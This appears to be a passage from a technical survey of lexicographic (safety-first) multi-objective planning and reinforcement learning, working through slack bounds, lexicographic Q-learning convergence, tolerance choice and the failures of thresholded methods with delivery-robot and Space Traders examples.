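Wray and Zilberstein (2015) make the same point generally in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. At any one belief, two plans are so unlikely to tie on the first objective that a planner without slack would often ignore the other objectives. They extend lexicographic value iteration to beliefs and prove the same slack bound for exact solutions.

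Exact solutions are rarely practical, because there are infinitely many beliefs. Point-based solvers calculate values only for a sample of them. Let $\delta_B$ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Wray and Zilberstein subtract an allowance for the resulting error from the per-step slack:

$$\eta = \max\left\{0,\; (1-\gamma)\delta - \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_B\right\}$$

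Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards on that objective. For a safety reward between -1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and a total slack of 0.02, the formula gives $0.002 - 10\,\delta_B$. This slack is positive only if $\delta_B$ is below 0.0002, which takes about 5,000 evenly spaced beliefs for the one unknown fact about the corridor. With a coarser sample, the formula returns zero, but the approximation error alone may exceed the total slack, so the guarantee no longer follows.

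In one version of the driving experiment, the car has to infer whether the driver is tired from a monitor that is right 75 per cent of the time. Planning 10 steps ahead for a Chicago map with 404 states took 399 seconds on a CPU, while planning 500 steps ahead took 37 seconds on a GPU. The two programs stored their data differently, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

Lesser and Abate found a mistake in the point-based method. For each sampled belief, the solver has to choose a plan for what the agent will do next. If it chooses separately for each objective, it may calculate the safety value for a plan in which the robot takes the ramp and the task value for one in which it takes the shortcut. From the depot, it would then report a safety value of 0 and a task value of 9.7892, but no policy achieves both. The solver has to apply the lexicographic comparison again at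 the next belief and use the same plan for both objectives. Lesser and Abate say that Wray and Zilberstein's claims about the method are incorrect without this correction.

The corrected method was tested on the maintenance of a boiler that gradually clogs up. Its condition runs from 0 (clean) to 100, a noisy sensor measures it, and the boiler effectively breaks down at 80. Cleaning costs 100 euros, and a dirtier boiler uses more fuel. The planner maximised the probability of avoiding a breakdown for 30 days, then minimised cost with a total slack of 0.1.

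A planner that considered only safety had the boiler cleaned at least every other day. The lexicographic planner had it cleaned once if its condition started above 26 and otherwise not at all. The probability of avoiding a breakdown fell by no more than 0.1, and only for some starting conditions below 26. For a boiler that started at 30, the saving seems to have come from choosing the cheapest of several equally safe policies, which a strict order would also have done. Lesser and Abate report no run with zero slack, which would separate this effect from the effect of the slack.

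The paper also gives the per-step slack as 1/30, although 0.1 divided by 30 is 1/300. If 1/30 is the value used, the bound allows a total loss of 1 and guarantees nothing, so the reassurance about safety comes from the computed breakdown probabilities.

In their other test, a heater had to keep a room between 17.5 and 22 degrees for five time steps while running as little as possible. They allowed a total slack of 0.3, mainly because approximation errors would have used up a smaller one. The computed probability of staying in range never fell by more than 0.1, and from some starting temperatures the heater ran for almost half as long.

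## Learning a safety-first policy by Q-learning

A planner needs to know the collision probabilities in advance. If nobody knows them, the robot has to estimate its action values from its own trips. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in the 1980s, does this with a table that holds one estimate for each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent changes one entry:

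$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new experience changes the old estimate. The maximum is the estimated value of the best action in $s'$, even if the agent explores by taking a different one.

### One table for each reward

The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues keeps a separate table $Q_i$ for each reward and compares the entries in order of priority. Let $A_1(s)$ be all the actions in state $s$, and let $\xi$ be the tolerance. Each table then narrows the choice for the next one:

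$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{a \in A_i(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{b \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,b) - \xi\Big\}$$

On every step, the agent does three things:

1. With a small probability it explores by choosing any action at random. Otherwise it applies the filter for each reward in turn and picks at random among the actions that pass all of them.
2. It takes the action and observes the next state $s'$ and one reward $r_i$ for each objective.
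3. It updates every table, using only the actions that the higher-priority tables permit in $s'$:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

The update for the safety table takes the maximum over all actions, as in ordinary Q-learning, while the update for the task table takes it only over actions that are about as safe as the safest one.

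Suppose the robot has already learned the correct values at the junction and uses a tolerance of 0.0005, so that the ramp and the lift are permitted there and the shortcut is not. It now takes the side corridor from the depot, where its task estimate for that action is 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 10) = 5.3$$

Further trips move the estimate towards 8, the true task value of the side corridor followed by the ramp.

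### The error in learning each table independently

It would be simpler to run ordinary Q-learning on each reward and apply the priority order only when choosing an action, but the task table would then take its maximum over all three actions at the junction. Its estimate for the side corridor would approach $-1 + 0.9 \times 11.988 = 9.7892$, the value of continuing to the shortcut, which the priority order rules out.

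In the original building this mistake is harmless, because the side corridor is the only permitted action at the depot. But suppose there is also a back staircase straight to the goal, with no risk of collision and a task reward of 9. The staircase is better than the side corridor followed by the ramp, which is worth only 8. A robot with independent tables compares 9 with 9.7892 and takes the side corridor. At the junction the safety table rules out the shortcut, so the robot takes the ramp and earns only 8. More experience does not help, because the task table already holds the correct values for a policy that the robot doesn't follow.

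Gábor and colleagues warned in 1998 that applying Q-learning to each reward component separately would "erroneously" use all actions in the maximum, and they gave the restricted version for two rewards. The same problem arises when an agent adds its rewards together. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars study a design in which several learners each estimate values for their own reward and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. The combined behaviour is suboptimal if the learners use Q-learning, because each learner's values are calculated as if future choices will serve its own reward alone. Using a rule called SARSA instead makes the combined policy optimal.

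### SARSA and double Q-learning

SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. A related rule, Expected SARSA, averages over the values of the actions the agent might take next. Skalse and colleagues allow either in their algorithm. Both avoid the error of independent tables because every table uses the lexicographic rule's choice of next action.

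This also changes the values in the safety table. With a tolerance of 0.002, the robot takes the shortcut, but lexicographic Q-learning still gives the side corridor a safety value of 0, the value of the safest possible continuation. SARSA's estimate approaches -0.0009, the risk of the route the robot takes.

SARSA's estimates also include the risk from the agent's own exploration. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a three-state problem. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 to an agent that never explores. But going right leads to a state where one action lowers the return, and an agent that acts at random half the time will sometimes take that action. For that agent, going right is worth 58.6 and going left 58.8.

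This caution is useful for a robot that will keep exploring in service, but it can also break ties between routes that would otherwise be equally safe. If the robot picks a random action on 5 per cent of its visits to the junction, it takes the shortcut a third of those times, which lowers the side corridor's safety value by about 0.000015. The back staircase has no such turning, so it looks slightly safer. With a tolerance of 0.0005 the robot still treats the two routes as equally safe, but with no tolerance it would ignore the task reward and always take the staircase.

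Double Q-learning corrects a different error, which is that the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This makes dangerous places look safer than they are. Suppose two routes each have a collision probability of 0.001 and the robot has tried each 500 times. There is an 85 per cent chance that the robot has had no collisions on at least one of them, in which case the larger of the two estimates is 0.

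To avoid overestimating actions that have had lucky outcomes, the agent keeps two value tables for each reward. On every update, it picks one of the two to change, with equal probability. It uses that table to find the best permitted action in the next state, but takes the action's value from the other table, because the same chance overestimate is unlikely to appear in both. The agent chooses its actions using the average of the two tables.

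### The convergence theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, with lexicographic Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA, under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every reward is bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode with probability 1.
- For each action in each state, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.
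- The tolerance is above 0 and below the smallest difference between the values of two actions in the same state, on any reward.

A second theorem gives the same result for double Q-learning. Both theorems cover only the case where values are stored in a table, and the neural-network and policy-gradient versions by the same authors need other assumptions. The guarantee also does not extend to methods that apply thresholds to the values. Tercan and Prabhu try to avoid this weakness by not relying on learned action values.

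The robot problem easily meets the first three conditions. The fourth requires the learning rates to have an infinite sum, so that the agent can recover from any starting guess, and a finite sum of squares, so that the effect of chance shrinks to zero. A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th try of an action satisfies both, since $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit while the squares add up to about 1.64. For the shortcut, which ends the episode, this rate makes the safety estimate equal to minus the observed frequency of collisions.

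A constant learning rate fails the fourth condition. At a rate of 0.01, the estimate for the shortcut keeps fluctuating around -0.001 with a standard deviation of about 0.0022, more than twice the gap that the robot has to detect.

An action's learning rate is zero on every step when the agent does not take it, so the learning rates can sum to infinity only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Exploration also has to fade if the agent is to end up following the best policy. Singh and colleagues show that an agent can meet both requirements by exploring with probability $c/n$ on its $n$th visit to a state, where $c$ is between 0 and 1.

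That schedule is very slow. In a million visits to the junction, the robot would make fewer than 15 exploratory moves on average, and fewer than 5 of them would be on the shortcut. With an exploration probability of $1/\sqrt{n}$, it would make about 2,000. The theorem guarantees the same limit for both schedules, but it doesn't bound how long either takes. Other methods, including the linear algorithm of Xue and colleagues, have bounds for finite amounts of data.

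### The proof, one reward at a time

The argument is by induction over the objectives. Nothing ranks above safety, so ordinary Q-learning or SARSA updates the safety table, and existing results apply. In a lemma from Singh and colleagues, each update moves an entry part of the way towards a target whose expected error is at most $\gamma$ times the largest current error in the table, plus a disturbance that fades to zero. If the condition on learning rates holds and the variance of the targets does not grow too fast, all errors shrink to zero with probability 1. Q-learning has no disturbance, while SARSA's comes from exploratory moves, which become rarer.

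The task table is harder, because its maximum depends on which actions are permitted, and early on the safety table may permit the wrong ones. Let $g$ be the smallest nonzero gap in safety value between the best action in a state and any other. Suppose every entry in the safety table is within $e$ of its true value. Actions that truly tie for best then have estimates at most $2e$ apart, while an action that is truly worse falls at least $g - 2e$ below the best estimate. The filter therefore keeps exactly the tied actions if

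$$2e \le \xi < g - 2e$$

Since $e$ shrinks to zero, this condition holds from some point on for any tolerance strictly between 0 and $g$. With the robot's gap of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.0005, it holds once $e$ is below 0.00025.

From then on, the agent learns the task table in a smaller MDP that contains only the equally safe actions. The table's earlier values are just a bad starting guess, and the agent recovers from it. The same argument applies to the third reward, with the task table narrowing the permitted set of actions, and to each lower-ranked reward in turn.

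Gábor and colleagues had also proposed analysing the components one after another, but without a tolerance. They argued that the set of best actions stops changing once the first component is close enough to its limit. The slow automatic door from the planning example shows why this is not enough. The door and the shortcut are equally safe, but the door looks slightly safer after every sweep, so the set settles on the door alone when it should contain both. A positive tolerance fixes this problem.

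### Exact ties and the size of the tolerance

Read literally, the fifth condition excludes the robot problem. The tolerance must be above 0 and below the smallest difference between two action values, but the ramp and the lift both have a safety value of 0, so that difference is 0 and no tolerance qualifies. If a problem does satisfy the condition, no two actions in any state tie on safety. The theorem would therefore cover only problems in which the safety table permits a single action in each state, so the task reward has no influence and ranking the objectives is pointless.

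The proof also works under a weaker condition, that the filter keeps exactly the actions that tie for best. This requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest *nonzero* gap between the best action's value and any other action's value. For lower-ranked rewards, only gaps among the actions still permitted matter. The theorem covers the robot under this weaker condition.

The robot's tolerance must be below 0.001, because the filter keeps any action whose shortfall is no larger than the tolerance, and at exactly 0.001 it keeps the shortcut. With a tolerance of 0.01, the robot learns to take the side corridor and the shortcut, which gives values of (-0.0009, 9.7892). At 0.02, the filter also keeps the crowded corridor, and the robot chooses at random between the two corridors because their task values, 9.8 and 9.7892, also differ by less than the tolerance.

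Giving each reward its own tolerance, in that reward's units, is safer than setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best value. A percentage does not suit a safety reward like the robot's, whose best value is 0, because any percentage of 0 gives a tolerance of 0.

Even a well-chosen tolerance needs accurate estimates. A collision either happens or does not, so the standard error of the shortcut's estimated risk after $n$ tries is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true risk. To bring this down to 0.0005, half the gap, the robot needs

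$$n = \frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{0.0005^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

tries, which will cause about four collisions. This is still not enough to be confident. With a tolerance of 0.0005, the robot continues to permit the shortcut if it has had two collisions or fewer in those 4,000 tries, and the chance of that is about 24 per cent.

### A tolerance that shrinks over time

The designer usually cannot know $g$ in advance, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is to start with a large tolerance and reduce it towards zero, so that it eventually falls below $g$, whatever its value. This works only if the tolerance shrinks more slowly than the estimation errors. Otherwise the filter starts to treat actions with equal true values as different.

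Suppose two routes both have a collision probability of 0.001, and the tolerance after $n$ tries of each is $1/n$. After a million tries of each, the difference between the two estimated probabilities has a standard error of about 0.000045, while the tolerance is 0.000001. The filter will almost always keep only the route that happened to have fewer collisions. More data makes the problem worse, because the tolerance shrinks faster than the standard error. The robot then chooses between the routes by chance and ignores the task reward.

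In longer problems the errors can shrink far more slowly, because each estimate depends on other estimates. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, bounds the error for learning rates of $1/n$ and discount factors above one half. When $R(1-\gamma)$ is below one half, the bound after $t$ steps is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t^{R(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $R$ is the frequency of the least sampled action divided by that of the most sampled one, counting each action in each state separately. Even if the learner samples all of them equally often, so that $R = 1$, a discount factor of 0.9 gives $t^{-0.1}$. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes ten billion times as many steps. A tolerance that has to shrink more slowly still, say as $t^{-0.05}$, would reach 0.001 after $10^{60}$ steps.

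This is an upper bound, and many problems are easier. At the robot's junction every action ends the episode, so the errors there fall as fast as those of ordinary averages. Szepesvari also points out that an agent can do better by estimating the transition probabilities and rewards and then planning with those estimates, which makes its errors shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. A tolerance of $t^{-0.4}$ would then shrink slowly enough, reaching 0.001 after about 32 million steps.

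A more flexible approach ties the margin to how much data the agent has on each action. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does this for lexicographic bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions in a single state. The method eliminates actions using confidence widths that narrow with more tries. These widths are harder to calculate when there are many states, because uncertainty about an action includes uncertainty about everything that may follow it.

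### The bound for an arbitrary tolerance

If the tolerance is too large, the agent may not reach the lexicographically optimal policy, but its losses on the top two rewards are limited. Skalse and colleagues show that, under the first four conditions, the loss on each of these rewards is in the limit at most

$$\frac{\xi}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. For safety, the reasoning is the same as for per-step slack. With a tolerance of 0.01 the bound for the robot is 0.1, although its actual loss is only 0.0009. A tolerance of 0.1 would give a bound of 1, which says nothing about a safety value that always lies between -1 and 0.

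The bound on the task reward holds because a looser safety filter still permits every action that a lexicographically optimal policy would take. The best attainable task value is therefore at least as high as under the exact lexicographic order. When the agent then chooses among the permitted actions by task value, it loses at most the tolerance in task value at each step.

This argument breaks down for a third reward, because an extra action that passes the safety filter can lead the task filter to discard the actions that were best for every reward below the task. Suppose noise ranks below the task, and the shortcut has a noise reward of -100 while everything else scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, the shortcut passes the safety filter. The task filter then picks the shortcut and discards the ramp, so the noise reward can't affect the choice. From the depot, the robot's noise value is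 about -90, whereas the lexicographically optimal policy scores 0. With the same tolerance, a noise reward of -10,000 would make the loss a hundred times larger.

Skalse and colleagues also state the bound for SARSA, but the part about the task reward can fail for that algorithm. For example, a building might have two junctions in a row, each with a safe ramp and a faster shortcut that has a collision probability of 0.001, as well as a safe but very slow passage from the depot to the goal. With a tolerance of 0.0015, the robot takes the shortcut at each junction, because each shortcut's risk alone is within the tolerance. At the depot, SARSA's value for the side corridor includes both risks, which come to about 0.0017 after discounting. That exceeds the tolerance, so the robot takes the slow passage.

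A lexicographically optimal robot would take the side corridor and both ramps, a route that is as safe as the passage and much faster. The bound allows a loss of 0.015 in task value, but the actual loss can grow well beyond that as the passage gets slower. Lexicographic Q-learning avoids this loss because it values the side corridor by its safest continuation and so still permits it. A designer who prefers SARSA for its more realistic risk estimates should therefore not rely on this bound when the tolerance is large.

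### A safe limit without safe training

The theorem guarantees a safe policy only in the limit, and the exploration it requires is unsafe. Trying the crowded corridor 4,000 times would cause about 80 collisions.

The robot can also act dangerously when it is not exploring. If the safety table starts at 0, an untested shortcut looks as safe as the ramp and has a higher task value, so the robot chooses it. On average, it takes the shortcut 1,000 times before the first collision gives it a reason to stop. Starting the table at -1 hardly helps, because a learning rate of $1/n$ replaces the starting value entirely after one safe trip.

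If exploration never fades, some of the danger remains after training. A robot that acts at random 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows the correct policy, collides about once in 1,900 deliveries. That is more than half the risk of always taking the shortcut, which the priority order is supposed to rule out. The owner should therefore switch exploration off before deploying the robot, unless it has to keep learning.

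Training in a simulator avoids harm to people, but the robot then learns the simulator's collision risks, which may differ from the real ones. Another precaution is masking, which withholds certain actions from the agent. Balogh notes that masking can give safety priority while the agent is still learning. The theorem then applies to the smaller problem without those actions, and someone has to know beforehand which ones to withhold.

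### Learning time with more rewards

When Skalse and colleagues ran their algorithms with different numbers of rewards, learning time grew less than proportionally to the number of rewards. Growth could have been proportional or faster, because each added reward needs another table, which depends on those above it. The researchers conclude that the algorithms can handle large numbers of objectives.

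This is plausible because each trip down the side corridor updates every table, so an additional reward does not need separate trips. While the higher tables are still converging, the lower ones can also learn the immediate rewards and the values of states where the set of permitted actions has stopped changing.

How much learning another reward adds also depends on how often actions tie. If ties are rare, the first reward or two will usually leave a single permitted action, and the remaining tables only evaluate a policy that the higher rewards have already fixed. A safety-first agent is useful mainly in problems like the robot's, where many states have several equally safe actions. In those problems, the task reward affects which action the agent chooses, and the task table cannot converge until the safety values are accurate enough to distinguish true ties from small differences in risk.

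## Why thresholds and chance events break the learned policy

Many agents use a threshold or a generous slack to give the task more influence, but the convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not cover them. On small problems whose best policy is easy to work out by hand, such agents may wait forever beside their goal, ignore the task, or settle on a policy slower than an equally safe alternative.

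### Three versions of thresholded Q-learning

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) is a family of methods that compare actions lexicographically after applying a threshold or slack to the higher-priority values. The original version, by Gábor and colleagues, clips each value while learning it. With a threshold $\tau_i$, every update moves the estimate for objective $i$ towards

$$\min\Big(\tau_i,\; r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} \hat{Q}_i(s',a')\Big)$$

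where $A_i(s')$ contains the actions that the higher-priority objectives permit in the next state. The agent then keeps the actions with the highest clipped value. A simpler version learns ordinary, unclipped values and permits every action whose value reaches the threshold. If none does, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Li and Czarnecki (2018) trained a simulated car in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found several faults in the clipped version. One is that clipping each sample before averaging gives a lower result than clipping the average. Suppose the delivery robot's safety threshold at the junction is -0.01. The shortcut's safety value is -0.001, which meets the threshold, so its clipped value should be -0.01, the same as the ramp's. But the robot learns from single trips. On average, 999 of every 1,000 trips by the shortcut give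 a clipped sample of -0.01 and one gives -1, so the mean is -0.01099. The ramp's estimate stays at -0.01, so the robot rejects a shortcut that its owner meant to allow.

Errors in the estimates add to this bias. A perfectly safe state has a clipped value of -0.01, which discounting turns into -0.009 and clipping turns back into -0.01. If its estimate is too low by 0.0012, the discounted value is about -0.0101, and the safe action leading there appears to fall below the threshold. The largest error that avoids this mistake is $(1/\gamma - 1)|\tau|$, which is about 0.0011 here and only 0.0001 with a discount factor of 0.99.

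Li and Czarnecki therefore learn unclipped values and permit any action whose value is within a fixed slack of the best action's value. Their update is the same as in Skalse and colleagues' algorithm, except that the slack replaces the small tolerance. When the agent explores for a lower-priority objective, it chooses at random only among the actions permitted under the higher-priority objectives.

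### What a threshold does to the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation lets an agent choose the best continuation from a state without knowing how it got there. This works under a strict lexicographic order because a continuation that ranks above another still does so after the same past reward is added to both, both are discounted, or both are mixed in the same proportion with some other branch of events. Choosing the best continuation in each state therefore produces the best policy overall.

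With a threshold, the best continuation can depend on reward already received. Suppose the owner wants no more than three wall scuffs per trip and doesn't care about reducing them further. At a junction, a fast route causes two scuffs and a slow one causes none. A robot that has scuffed the wall once can take the fast route, but a robot at the same junction that has scuffed it twice must take the slow one.

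Adding the number of scuffs so far to the state solves this problem. If the rewards are discounted, the state also needs the time step, which determines how much future reward counts relative to the total so far (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024, *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*).

A limit on risk is harder to handle. Suppose the owner accepts a collision risk of 0.0015 per delivery, and the route has two junctions, each with a safe ramp and a shortcut whose risk is 0.001. Taking both shortcuts would carry a risk of about 0.002, so the robot may take the second only if it did not take the first. But the first shortcut changes the safety total only on trips that end in a collision there, so a robot that reaches the second junction has a total of 0 whichever way it came. Recording the reward received so far therefore does not help, because it does not show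 which way the robot came.

Scoring each episode against a limit and then averaging the scores gives the expected scalarised return (ESR). Averaging the rewards over episodes and then scoring the average gives the scalarised expected return (SER). The limit of three scuffs per trip is an ESR limit, and the limit on collision risk is an SER limit.

### A corridor where the agent never arrives

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of three states that leads to a goal. In each state it can move forward or wait. The top objective gives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8. The second objective gives -1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else.

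| State | Forward, unclipped | Wait, unclipped | Forward, clipped | Wait, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps from the goal | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| Two steps from the goal | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
| Next to the goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

With unclipped values, waiting next to the goal scores 0.9. That meets the threshold and avoids the penalty, so the agent waits. The 0.9 is correct only if the agent enters the goal on the next step, but on that step it faces the same comparison and waits again. It never reaches the goal, so its actual return on the top objective is 0.

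With clipped values, the agent reaches the goal, but only the final step's value reaches the threshold. Before that step, the agent takes the action with the highest clipped value, and the second objective has no influence. Suppose the floor between the middle state and the last one is wet, with a penalty on the second objective, and a dry detour takes one step longer. From the middle state, the detour's unclipped value on the top objective is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which meets the threshold. Its clipped value is only 0.648, compared with 0.72 for the direct route, so the agent walks through the water.

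The slack version can fail in the same way as the unclipped one. With a per-step slack of 0.1, waiting next to the goal is just barely permitted, and an agent that waits there forever loses the whole reward of 1, which equals the bound of $0.1/(1-0.9)$. A smaller slack gets this agent to the goal, but in a longer corridor, the agent loses less by waiting in states farther from the goal. With a per-step slack of 0.02, an agent that starts 17 steps away may wait there forever, because the goal is worth only 0.185 from that distance and one step of delay reduces that by 0.0185. The loss stays within the total slack of 0.2, so the guarantee holds even though the agent does nothing.

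A strict order with discounting avoids this failure, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the value lost by one step of delay in the most distant state. The signs of this failure are episodes that run until the time limit and a predicted value far above the return the agent collects. In the corridor, the unclipped table's predicted value from the start is 0.81, but the measured return is 0.

### Which combinations of objectives fail

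Tercan and Prabhu classify these problems by their kinds of objective. An endpoint objective gives reward only when the episode ends, while a path objective also gives reward along the way. A terminating objective, such as a penalty for each step, pushes the agent to finish. The table combines their results with earlier ones they review.

| Objective with the threshold | Last objective | Result for TLQ |
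|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked in a treasure-hunting test |
| Endpoint, non-terminating | Driving objectives | Worked in the tests of Li and Czarnecki |
| Path | Any | Can fail, because TLQ ignores reward already received |
| Endpoint, terminating | Non-terminating | Can fail, as in the corridor |

Each success is a single demonstration and does not guarantee success on other problems of the same kind. Tercan and Prabhu ran TLQ on a benchmark with six objectives, in which the agent walks down a tree to find a particular fruit. The problem belongs to the first row, but the agent failed to find the right fruit.

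A penalty for a collision that ends the episode belongs in the second row, the favourable case for a safety-first robot. A count of scuffs is a path objective. The last row applies when safety means reaching a place, such as getting a patient out of a burning building, and nothing in the task rewards speed.

The failure in the last row appears in a small maze. The start is two steps from the goal, with a penalty tile in between, and a four-step detour avoids the tile. Reaching the goal ranks first and is worth $R$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first step of the detour has a value of $0.729R$, compared with $0.9R$ for the direct route, so the agent needs a slack of at least $0.171R$ to permit the detour. But at the end of the detour, next to the goal, the agent can bump into the wall instead of entering. The one-step delay lowers the value by $0.1R$, so preventing it requires a slack below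 $0.1R$.

No single slack meets both conditions. In general they require

$$\gamma(1-\gamma^2) < 1-\gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma(1+\gamma) < 1$$

which holds only for discount factors below about 0.62. Designers usually choose values close to 1. Giving the agent -1 for every step away from the goal, instead of a reward at the goal, does not solve the problem either.

Another fault appears in a longer maze with four rows of penalty tiles, where avoiding any row takes two extra steps. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, so a sensible compromise is to walk round only the first and last. With a fixed threshold on unclipped values, any level low enough to permit a detour near the start also permits every later one, because values rise as the agent approaches the goal. Slack has the opposite effect. A two-step delay lowers the value most near the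 goal, so a slack that permits the last detour permits all the earlier ones. Either way, the agent also walks round the middle rows, and it can do so even when the second objective rewards finishing quickly. The symptom is that the agent's willingness to sacrifice the top objective changes with its distance from the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu also report two repairs that didn't work. They replaced Q-learning with SARSA, hoping that more realistic values would stop the agent from waiting, but the policy oscillated. The corridor shows how this can happen. While the agent waits next to the goal, SARSA's value for waiting falls towards 0, so waiting is no longer permitted. Once the agent goes forward again, the value of an occasional wait rises towards 0.9, and waiting is permitted again.

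Their other attempt gave the second objective its own slack, then used the top objective to choose among the remaining actions. This helps in the small maze, where entering the goal and bumping into the wall are equally good for the second objective. It would not help in the corridor, where waiting is better for the second objective. They describe the result as only half successful.

The best-supported remedy is to make the last objective reward finishing, since TLQ worked in the treasure hunt, where the last objective was to save time. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.2 per wait would give waiting forever a penalty of 2 on the second objective, more than the penalty of 1 for entering. If the designer has a model, Pineda and colleagues' linear program applies slack to the whole policy. In the small maze, a total slack of $0.171R$ then permits the detour but not a failure to arrive. Tercan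 and Prabhu turn to a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly and solved both kinds of maze in some runs.

### Risk that appears only in other branches

The two shortcuts showed that a risk limit can depend on trips that ended earlier. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates this difficulty with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It can make each leg of the journey in three ways, and a failure on either leg ends the episode.

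| Way of travelling | Success, outward | Mean time, outward | Success, return | Mean time, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The agent should complete at least 88 per cent of missions and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. Five of the nine deterministic policies are enough to explain the result.

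| Outward | Return | Probability of success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1 | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |

An agent that applies the threshold to its action values in each state doesn't find the best deterministic policy, which is to go out directly and return indirectly. At planet B, the direct and indirect routes both meet the threshold and teleporting doesn't, so the agent chooses the direct route, the faster of the two. With that choice fixed, the success probabilities at planet A are 0.9 for going indirectly, 0.81 for going directly and 0.765 for teleporting. Only the indirect route meets the threshold, so the agent goes out indirectly and returns directly.

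This policy takes 19.9 units of time, compared with 14.5 for the best one, and is no more likely to succeed. Choosing the outward route at random at the start of each episode does better on both objectives. If the agent teleports out in 65 per cent of episodes, takes the indirect route out in the rest, and always returns by the indirect route, it succeeds with probability 0.9025 and takes 13.225 units of time on average.

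The agent goes wrong because it uses up its allowance for risk at the last opportunity, where the risk saves little time. Going directly saves 6.5 units on the way out but only 2.1 on the way back. Replacing the threshold with slack does not produce the best policy either. With a per-step slack below 0.1, the agent takes the indirect route both times. From 0.1 up to 0.15, it goes directly both times, and its success rate drops to 0.81. With any larger slack, it teleports both times.

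Vamplew and colleagues trace the difficulty to earlier work on planning by Bryce and colleagues. In an example from that work, chance determines which of two branches the agent follows.

| Branch | Probability | Careful plan | Cheap plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.2 | Cost 50, success 1 | Cost 10, success 0.5 |
| Common | 0.8 | Cost 30, success 0.75 | Cost 0, success 0 |

The agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time on average across the two branches. An agent that requires 60 per cent within each branch chooses the careful plan in both. Its average penalty is then 35, including 1 for the initial move, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Using the low-penalty plan in the rare branch and the careful plan in the common one would reduce the average penalty to 27 and still meet the requirement, with a 70 per cent success rate. To find this combination, the agent has to know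 how likely each branch is and what it would do in the other one.

A strict order avoids this problem because the safest choice in each state gives the safest policy overall. In Space Traders, that policy is to travel indirectly both ways. With a threshold or slack, one possible sign of the problem is that the agent takes its risks late in the episode, even where an earlier risk would save more. A designer can check for this by listing every policy in a small version of the task and comparing the learned policy with the best one.

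### Attempts to repair Space Traders

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) tested several remedies in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. They trained each agent 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each time, and counted how often the final policy was the best deterministic one. They either held the learning rate at 0.01 or decayed it steadily from there to zero. Even the baseline agent's state included the expected reward of its past actions.

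| Method | Best policy, constant rate | Best policy, decayed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Visit statistics | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choice among whole policies | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The baseline's results confirm the hand analysis. With a decayed learning rate, all 20 runs ended with the policy that goes out indirectly and returns directly. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned the right policy.

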